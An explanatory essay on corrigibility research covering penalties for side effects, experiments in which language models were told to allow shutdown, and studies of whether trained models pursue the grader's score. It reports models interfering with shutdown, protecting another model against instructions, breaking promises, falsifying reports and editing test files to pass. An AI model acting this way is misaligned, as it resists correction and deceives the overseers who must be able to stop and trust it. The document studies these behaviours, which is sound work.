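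Harms accepted that this was a different and neat idea. An agent building paperclip factories can check each step against its final goal, if it has one. Even without a final goal, it can restrict itself to local, reversible steps that seldom do harm. Harms still expected such constraints to be either brittle or crippling. A corrigible agent that is unsure whether a step is too drastic can ask the person it serves, but the factory-building agent may not serve anyone in particular. Harms thought the idea more promising as a source of rules of thumb or training examples for corrigible agents. Wentworth didn't expect hard constraints either, and suggested that many goals might lead to the same system of "property rights" for an agent to respect.

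An agent without a terminal goal also needs a source for the values of its other goals. In the egg example, those values all come from the value of the dishes. One commenter suggested arranging goals in a circle, like a video game player who kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to kill monsters. With the discount of 0.9 from the four-state kitchen and no other reward, the value of killing monsters is 0.9 times that of gaining experience, and the value of gaining experience is 0.9 times that of killing monsters. The value of killing monsters is therefore 0.81 times itself, so it must be 0. Without the discount, the two values would only have to be equal, so they could be any number.

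*price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a later post on LessWrong, works out the mathematics of prices in a network of factories. The price of each factory's output equals its direct usefulness plus the value of what others can make from it. Prices therefore pass reward from the whole economy down to its parts, much as the Bellman equation passes value back from the delivered coffee. The post acknowledges that the chain still ends with consumers' utility functions, and leaves open what is "all the way up".

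Wentworth might answer by averaging prices over many possible goals. Suppose eggs have a price of 2.5 under eight goals out of ten and 0 under the others, for an average of 2. A quiet night might have a price of 50 under one goal in a thousand and 0 under the rest, for an average of 0.05. One commenter recalled a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods. The friends thought they were disturbing nobody, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels. Another commenter said that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen livable for cockroaches, though they might still let designers specify a goal less precisely.

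That comparison seems right, and it isn't reassuring. Much of what people care about isn't useful for most other goals, so an average over goals will give it too little weight. One proposed remedy is to maximize the product of the candidate goals' scores instead of their sum, so that reducing any of them to zero makes the total score zero. This would protect the quiet night if it were on the list. But the longer the list, the more likely it is that every plan scores zero on something, leaving the agent paralysed, as Harms feared.

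The convergence may also be weak. *The Veto Variable* reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. Gallow wouldn't put the chance that such an agent will promote even its own survival above 50%.

### Keeping other goals within reach

One commenter noticed a resemblance to attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2020. It penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. The designers choose some side goals and a baseline action *a*₀, such as doing nothing. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total the agent could expect on side goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward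 becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose the cake-baking agent's only side goal is the omelette. If the agent does nothing, six eggs remain, enough for an omelette worth 18. If it uses three eggs in the cake, the other three can make an omelette worth 15, so the penalty is λ × 3/18. At λ = 18 the agent uses three eggs, as it did at the right price. At λ = 9 it uses four, and at λ = 54 it uses only two.

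Unlike a list of forbidden tricks, the method can deter the robot from tricks that nobody thought of in advance. Suppose the coffee robot has a 0.01 chance of being switched off, and fetching tea is a side goal worth 1, with the same risk. Locking the kitchen door raises the expected value of tea from 0.99 to 1, which incurs a penalty of about 0.0101λ, while the expected gain in coffee is only 0.01. At λ = 1 the penalty outweighs the gain, so the robot leaves the door unlocked. The same calculation deters it from lying to the owner or disconnecting the switch.

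But the formula penalizes gains as well as losses. It would penalize a cook for cleaning a counter, even though this makes better omelettes possible, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's chef would clean it gladly. The formula also measures only what the agent itself could do. If the agent hides the eggs in a cupboard that only it can open, it can still make as good an omelette as before, so the penalty is zero even though the other cooks have no eggs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes the method in general terms for protecting the agent's own options.

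The agent's penalty also depends on the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that comparing the kitchen with its initial state may penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as other cooks using eggs. The paper's method instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalizes only harmful effects.

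Overman and Bayati list three further problems. The designers have to compute the best achievable result for every side goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Overman and Bayati's scheme replaces the side goals with scores from a group of overseers, and raises or lowers λ according to the observed harm.

Other designs put safety ahead of the main goal, so the agent can't trade one for the other. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* first rules out plans that are unacceptable to the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its objective using only the plans that remain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps its safety terms separate from the task reward and ranks them above it. Harms would go further and make corrigibility the only goal, since any other goal gives an AI a reason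 to resist shutdown. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, not even a benchmark. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested their own experiment: train a system to solve large tasks alongside many copies of itself and see whether it picks up the habits of a good cook.

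## Language models told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown

Harms was looking for tests of AI systems whose only goal is corrigibility. Researchers have tested whether ordinary language models accept shutdown, which is one part of corrigibility. They have to infer what such a model pursues from its behaviour, whereas they can look up the reward function of an MDP. In the best-known experiments, the user tells the model to solve some problems and also to allow a shutdown that comes before it has finished, so the two instructions conflict.

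### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, published its first results in May 2025. A model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. It could make the request and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

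The table shows how many times out of 100 four models interfered, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported.

| Model | No instruction about shutdown | Instruction to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini (OpenAI) | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3 | 0 |

The results without an instruction to allow shutdown are weak evidence of anything troubling. The user had asked only for solutions, and an office worker who sees a restart notice in the middle of a job usually postpones the restart. The results with that instruction matter more, because the user had asked the model both to find solutions and to allow shutdown.

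Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, extended Palisade's experiments to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) interfered with shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about it. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The next table shows Grok 4's results, with the figures for no instruction and for the system prompt taken from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

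| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interrupts the task | 67% |
| Give shutdown priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer writes to set up an application, which comes before the user's messages. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so moving the instruction there should have made its models more obedient. In a later experiment, codex-mini interfered with shutdown in 47% of runs, although the instruction explicitly covered unfinished tasks. Palisade had changed several details since the first runs, and moving the instruction to the system prompt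 had the largest effect.

Nobody has explained this. When the instruction to allow shutdown came from the user, some models justified their interference by saying that the developer's instructions outranked the user's. Palisade suspects that they made up this justification afterwards, since the same models interfered even more often when the developer gave the instruction.

Thorstad argues that the interference with shutdown came largely from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. That is true when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message. When it was in the system prompt, OpenAI's codex-mini and o4-mini also interfered often.

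### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also from 2025. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar set of maths problems and told it to submit all its answers at the end. If it was shut down partway through, it would therefore lose the answers it already had as well as the chance to solve the remaining problems.

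DeepMind also measured compliance more strictly than Palisade, which had counted only successful interference as resistance. In DeepMind's test, a run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. A model that saved its work and then let the shutdown happen would fail this test, even though it would pass Palisade's.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
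|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No warning, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Many of the failures in DeepMind's test were attempts to submit early or save results, which a user might have welcomed. The 7% is therefore less alarming than it may seem beside Palisade's first results, in which Gemini interfered in 9 of 100 runs.

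DeepMind also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both complied every time. The true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% after 1,000 runs with no failures, or up to about 0.6% after 500. The researchers expect that resistance could reappear in a modified environment.

Gemini's written reasoning gave some evidence about why it failed to comply. In every failure that followed a warning, the model wrote that it needed to finish its main task or save its progress. It also considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 89% of these failures, compared with 33% of failures without a warning.

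A commenter thought the advance warning was clear enough that the resistance was still strange, since someone told before a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anyone came to take it wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison. If a player found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, many players would assume that the real puzzle was how to take the key and keep playing.

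BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent replication on o4-mini, with 100 runs for each wording. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of runs when Palisade's instruction was in the system prompt, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own runs. It never interfered when the wording was modelled on DeepMind's.

### Why Palisade's clearest wording fell short

Palisade also told models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and some still interfered. DeepMind's stricter measure can't explain its better results, because it makes full compliance harder to reach. When DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

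One difference is that DeepMind's instructions explained how to comply. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice, apparently taking this as the way to accept shutdown, so they told it to keep requesting problems. They also put the instruction in the user's message, where Palisade had found that models obey it more often.

DeepMind's wording may well have worked on Grok 4, the most resistant model in Palisade's experiments, but DeepMind didn't test that model.

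### Ambiguous or outweighed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted shutdown because they had two instructions they couldn't both follow, and it was unclear which took priority. They see this as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than evidence that the models have an agenda of their own.

Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* reaches the same verdict, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised the work. It reports a similar pattern in an arithmetic test whose documentation said that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. These rates fell to 4.2% and 0% after the researchers removed a sentence that could be read as a request for low scores and made other changes. But the changes also made the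 threat less prominent, so they may have weakened the motive to avoid it as well as the confusion about what was being asked.

Palisade replied that DeepMind had refuted a claim Palisade never made. Its researchers attribute the resistance mainly to something like a drive to complete tasks, and report that Nanda agrees. The idea of a "survival drive" spread largely through headlines such as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade did test for such a drive by telling models that they would never run again after a shutdown, and every model it tested interfered with shutdown more often. Palisade called that prompt unrealistic and the result hard to interpret. DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model did not increase interference. But DeepMind tried the threat only together with the instruction to put shutdown first, and that instruction could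 have hidden a mild preference for survival.

The two groups therefore agree that the models were trying to finish the task, but disagree about how much the ambiguity excuses the models' behavior. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade answers that models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions.

A commenter on DeepMind's post went further and argued that finishing the task is the motive Russell warned about in the coffee debate. On this view, the model works out that a shutdown would prevent it from solving the problems, and it allows the shutdown only because an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. Clear wording would then fix only one unwanted behaviour, and users would need a separate fix for each of the others. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people stop machines, similarly treats an instruction to allow shutdown as only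 one more consideration for the model to weigh.

The results so far can't settle this. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 1 to a user who wants them finished, and preventing a shutdown is worth −3 to a user who wants the shutdown. A model that is unsure which the user wants will interfere if it thinks the probability that the user wants the problems finished is above 0.75. A model that is sure what the user wants, but gives finishing a weight of 1, will interfere if it gives obedience a weight below 1. Clearer wording lowers the probability in the first model and raises the weight of obedience in the second, so both stop interfering.

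The two models should differ in how they treat methods of preventing shutdown that nobody has mentioned. Once the unsure model understands that the user wants the shutdown, it has no reason to prevent it by any method. The other model has a reason to look for a method that the instruction doesn't cover. In one of Palisade's runs, a model seemed to do this, like the coffee robot locking the kitchen door. It wrote that its instructions required it to allow a shutdown if one happened, but did not forbid it to take preventive measures. A single explanation is weak evidence, though, because models often describe their own behaviour wrongly, and some that had interfered wrote that they had followed their instructions.

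The commenter also proposed testing the model by telling it only that its real goal was to obey the user's intent, and predicted that it would still resist shutdown. A DeepMind researcher predicted the same, but because the user's intent would be unclear to the model in such a strange situation. This test therefore wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

Their real disagreement is about how dangerous it is for a model to resist shutdown for the sake of a task it has just been given. The DeepMind researcher is much less worried by this than by a model that carries a goal of its own from one conversation to the next, since users can set limits when they assign a task. The commenter thinks the risk is about the same, because almost any task gives a model the same reason to avoid shutdown, which it can infer anew each time. The DeepMind researcher has the better case if models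 reliably follow limits written in plain language, but Grok 4's 67% is evidence that some did not in 2025.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a language model that controlled a robot. As before, instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of 2026 models. The researchers took records of unfinished software work, inserted a request to stop, and noted whether each model stopped or tried to continue. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, on two standard benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The study isn't an exact replication, because the models had no opportunity to tamper with a shutdown mechanism.

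When the models could check whether a request to stop carried the signature of their authorised operator, they failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the check. They also hid requests to stop in files and data that the models had to read for their tasks, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

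| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

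Without the check, a model can have a low failure rate because it stops for almost any request, genuine or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the requests that anyone could have planted in a file. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost all of those but kept working after 23% of the genuine requests. With the check, it stopped every time, which suggests that it had mostly been unsure who was asking.

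This ambiguity differs from the one in Palisade's test, where the instruction had a clear source but an unclear priority. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method tests only what a model does after a request arrives. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

The SWE-chat results bear on the escape-room explanation because two other language models, acting as judges, found these tests much harder to tell from ordinary use than the benchmark tests. Four of the seven models always stopped in the SWE-chat tests, but Qwen failed to stop 6.1% of the time, so resistance also occurs in settings that don't look like puzzles.

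### The problems as an end or as part of a request

A single sentence about shutdown reduced interference by o3 and GPT-5 from around 90% to 2% or less. It would have made no difference if solving the problems had been the models' only goal, as coffee is for the coffee robot. These two models behaved much more like the request robot, which would solve the problems because the user wants them solved.

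Grok 4's behaviour is harder to interpret. A user's request to allow shutdown even if it interrupts the task removes most of the ambiguity, but it barely changed what Grok 4 did. Only an instruction to put shutdown above everything else had a larger effect. This suggests that Grok 4 gives finishing the task a weight of its own, although careless reading of instructions could also explain the results.

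DeepMind's control, in which shutdown came after the task, doesn't distinguish between these readings, because both robots would comply at that point. The request robot would comply because the user asks it to, and the coffee robot because it has delivered the cup and has nothing left to gain. The control is evidence against a strong drive to survive, since a model with such a drive would have resisted even after finishing the task.

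Cancelling the task is a better test, because it removes the request robot's reason to continue but not the coffee robot's. One of the six messages in Biyani and colleagues' experiments said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. With the signature check available, this message had the lowest failure rate on all three sets of tasks. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a message that a human overseer had ordered a halt had a rate of 0.4% without mentioning cancellation.

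The failures that remain look more like the coffee robot's. In about 61% of those on SWE-chat, the model had already verified the signature, so doubt about who was asking can't explain them. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 once confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. When another message warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered it to stop, it took this as a reason to work faster. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, however, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command for postponing.

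In the four-state kitchen, the errand becomes more valuable as the robot gets closer to delivery, so an agent that values finishing should resist shutdown most near the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the task to 1.2% late. But on Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it stayed about the same throughout.

In another experiment, reported by Fortune (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses reversed the conflict by giving seven models a task that would shut down a different AI model if they completed it. All seven disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model. Neither a drive to finish tasks nor a wish to do what the user asked can explain this, so such models probably have motives besides whatever explains Palisade's results.

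Palisade's best guess about its results, quoted in Live Science, is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks above following instructions carefully. If so, the models may have first finished tasks to get reward and then come to pursue finishing for its own sake, like the keys in the chest experiment. A commenter on DeepMind's post suggested testing this by training a goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt. A DeepMind researcher expected such a model to resist shutdown more strongly.

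## Whether trained language models pursue the task or the score

Palisade guessed that training had taught some models to value finishing tasks. But in reinforcement learning, a language model gets reward when an automated grader, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests, scores its attempt highly. Finishing the task is only the usual way to get a high score, so a model may have learned to pursue the score instead.

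Suppose developers train a model on thousands of office errands, one of which is fetching coffee. At least three objectives would lead it to fetch the coffee. It may value each finished errand for its own sake. It may want to serve the user, and fetch coffee as a way to do that. Or it may want whatever the grader rewards, and fetch coffee only because doing so scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this third disposition reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, all three models behave alike and earn the same scores, so developers can't tell from the scores which objective a model has.

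Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, describes a motivation as a pattern inside the model that makes it more likely to choose actions expected to lead to a particular result. Training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring actions. If separate patterns for getting coffee, helping the user and earning a high score all lead the model to fetch the cup, training can strengthen all three, and the model may end up with a mixture of motivations.

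Adding training tasks often exposes a wrong objective. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Levels with the coin on the left would penalize that habit. But a model that works out what its grader rewards will score well on every new task, so adding tasks doesn't penalize reward-seeking. Agents other than language models also often pursue unintended goals in new environments, and nobody has a principled way to predict which goals. This led Brown and Young (2026) to study more than 100 sequences of training tasks in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

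The score can itself be a subgoal. A model might seek high scores for their own sake, or because a low score would lead its developers to change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model, since both do what they expect the grader to reward while they are being graded. They would behave differently from each other once the grader had no more power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, so a test for reward-seeking may also detect some of these.

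### Teaching two copies opposite things

Some models discuss their graders in their written reasoning. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model gave an even number. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore change what the model believes about the grader and observe whether its behaviour changes to match.

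They do this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that all present the same false claim as fact. Putting the claim in the prompt would work less well, because the model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and act as it thinks the testers want.

The researchers needed a behaviour that nobody had strong reasons to prefer, so they chose three points of programming style, including whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. At first they taught a model only one party's preference, but the results were ambiguous because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style because it had learned that European Union law required it, reasoning that the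 leadership must want to obey the law.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotes and *R*₂ how often the second does, the measure is

gap = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with users. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes in very common or very rare behaviours. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point but roughly doubles the odds.

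To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each version served. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version having learned its role least well, but the result also leaves some doubt about how well the method detects a model that serves users.

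### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a single o3 run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering the three points of style and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

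On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, whereas all the gaps should have grown if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

The researchers also tested honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

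| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any lie as a failure, reasoned that the grader would probably run tests, made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

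The 9% is as important as the 87%. When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though leadership wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model valued honesty. But the model kept its promise largely as a means to something else, and broke it when keeping it no longer served that end.

This doesn't establish that the score was the model's only objective. If it had been, and the model had absorbed the documents perfectly, the figures would have been close to 100% and 0%. The early checkpoint also broke its promise less often after retraining on either set of documents than before, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length. So retraining on documents can change more than the belief it targets.

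Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to its grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. When the grader and another party disagreed about a point of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version. The documents used in the comparison never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

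### One run and a failed replication

The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, tested mostly on short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that any such training turns a model into a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, so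 both results can be right.

Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of another kind from a newer model. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model represents the grader internally, and that these representations grow during training even when the model doesn't write about grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the representation helped the model earn reward, but a model that wanted only to serve users might also find it useful to know how its work would be checked.

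A low rate of cheating doesn't show whether a model pursues the task or the score. A model that serves the user would rarely cheat, but a reward-seeker would also rarely cheat if it expected the grader to catch it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Even at a low rate, cheating can become likely over many opportunities. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% chance, the probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities would be about 55%.

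### Why some habits spread

Whether a model becomes a reward-seeker depends on which habits its training strengthens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework is meant to help developers find and remove the pressures that spread bad traits.

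A related piece of mathematics comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change from one generation to the next, also describes traits during reinforcement learning. In its standard form, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E[*w* Δ*z*]/*w̄*.

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in an answer, *z̄* is its average, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term is selection, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The second term is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next.

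Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. One round of training makes each successful answer 1.2 times as likely relative to the failures, so *w* is 1.2 for successes and 1 for failures. The average *w* is then 1.1 across all answers and 1.12 among those that mention the grader. If nothing else changes, the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1.12/1.1, or 50.9%. The trait spreads because it goes along with success, even though nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues call this process hitchhiking.

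### Two strategies and thirty tasks

*Physics of RL*, an analysis based on a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why this could happen, suppose a model can succeed at an errand in two ways. It can use a method that suits only that errand, such as checking the kitchen first when someone wants coffee, or it can work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which works on every errand. At the start, the model uses the first method in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%, and it fails in the other 94%.

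The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads under a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. With each batch of attempts, a behaviour's log-weight, which is the logarithm of its relative probability, grows by

Δθ = κη × π × *Ā*,

where κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *Ā* is the behaviour's average advantage, meaning how far its score exceeds the average for the same task.

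Both strategies always succeed in this example, so they have the same advantage. The example assumes that κη × *Ā* starts at 0.1 and that the developers have enough computing power for 60 batches, divided equally among the errands. Each errand's own method gains weight only in that errand's batches, while reading the grader gains weight in all 60. The two middle columns use the starting shares throughout. The last column shows what happens if training continues until nearly every attempt succeeds, with the weight of failed attempts held constant for simplicity.

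| Kinds of errand | Gain for each errand's own method | Gain for reading the grader | Final share of successes from reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | over 99% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.06 | over 99% |

The turning point is five errands because the errand's own method starts out five times as common as reading the grader. With more than five errands, reading the grader gains faster, and its lead in growth widens as it becomes more common. If the model had read the grader in only 0.5% of attempts at the start, the turning point would have been ten errands. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start.

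But serving the user also works on every errand. Suppose the model starts by doing what the user means in 3% of attempts and reading the grader in 1%, and both always succeed. Both strategies gain from all 60 batches, however many errands there are, and serving the user gains three times as fast. Varying the errands weakens narrow habits without giving either of these general strategies an advantage over the other.

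Errors by the grader favor a model that predicts what the grader will reward over one that serves the user. Suppose the grader marks down what the user wanted on one errand in 20. Serving the user then succeeds 95% of the time, while predicting the grader correctly succeeds every time. Once the model succeeds on about 95% of its attempts, serving the user is no better than average, so training stops reinforcing it but continues to reinforce predicting the grader. That habit can take a long time to spread if it starts out rare. A model that often misjudged its grader would also lose reward, though Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes.

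The example leaves out a lot, including that real strategies overlap. A model that learns to check the kitchen for coffee may also get better at looking for the post. But the example suggests that developers could intervene in two places, by making serving the user more common before reinforcement learning starts and by correcting the grader where it disagrees with users. The Beam researchers used predictions from their formula in roughly this way to suppress unwanted habits such as needless formatting, by filtering or by changing the reward. Reward-seeking would be harder to target, because developers can't see a motive in the answer the way they can see formatting.

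### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's stated aim is closest to the request robot, whose objective is to fulfil requests, and specifically to one that does what each requester means. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An order to fetch coffee is then strong evidence of what someone wants, much as in inverse reward design, but finishing the errand isn't an end in itself.

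A written aim affects a model's objective only through training, which again needs a grader. If the grader scores faithfulness accurately, a faithful model and a reward-seeker will both score highly. Further training may then teach the reward-seeker only which situations call for faithful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this from earlier work, in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They also note that they did not test the Model Spec as a separate party, so it may have influenced o3 more than the grader did.

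"Inoculation prompting" is a partial remedy that changes the instruction instead of the grader. During training, developers tell the model that the behaviour the grader rewards is acceptable. For example, if a trick can pass a flawed test, they permit the trick in the prompt. The model then no longer defies the user by using it, so training doesn't strengthen a habit of putting the grader first. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

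Their method could also help explain the shutdown tests. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards finished maths problems while users want it to allow shutdown, and teach another copy that the grader rewards allowing shutdown while users want the problems finished. A model that values finishing for its own sake would interfere with shutdown in both cases. One that serves users would interfere only in the second case, and a reward-seeker only in the first.
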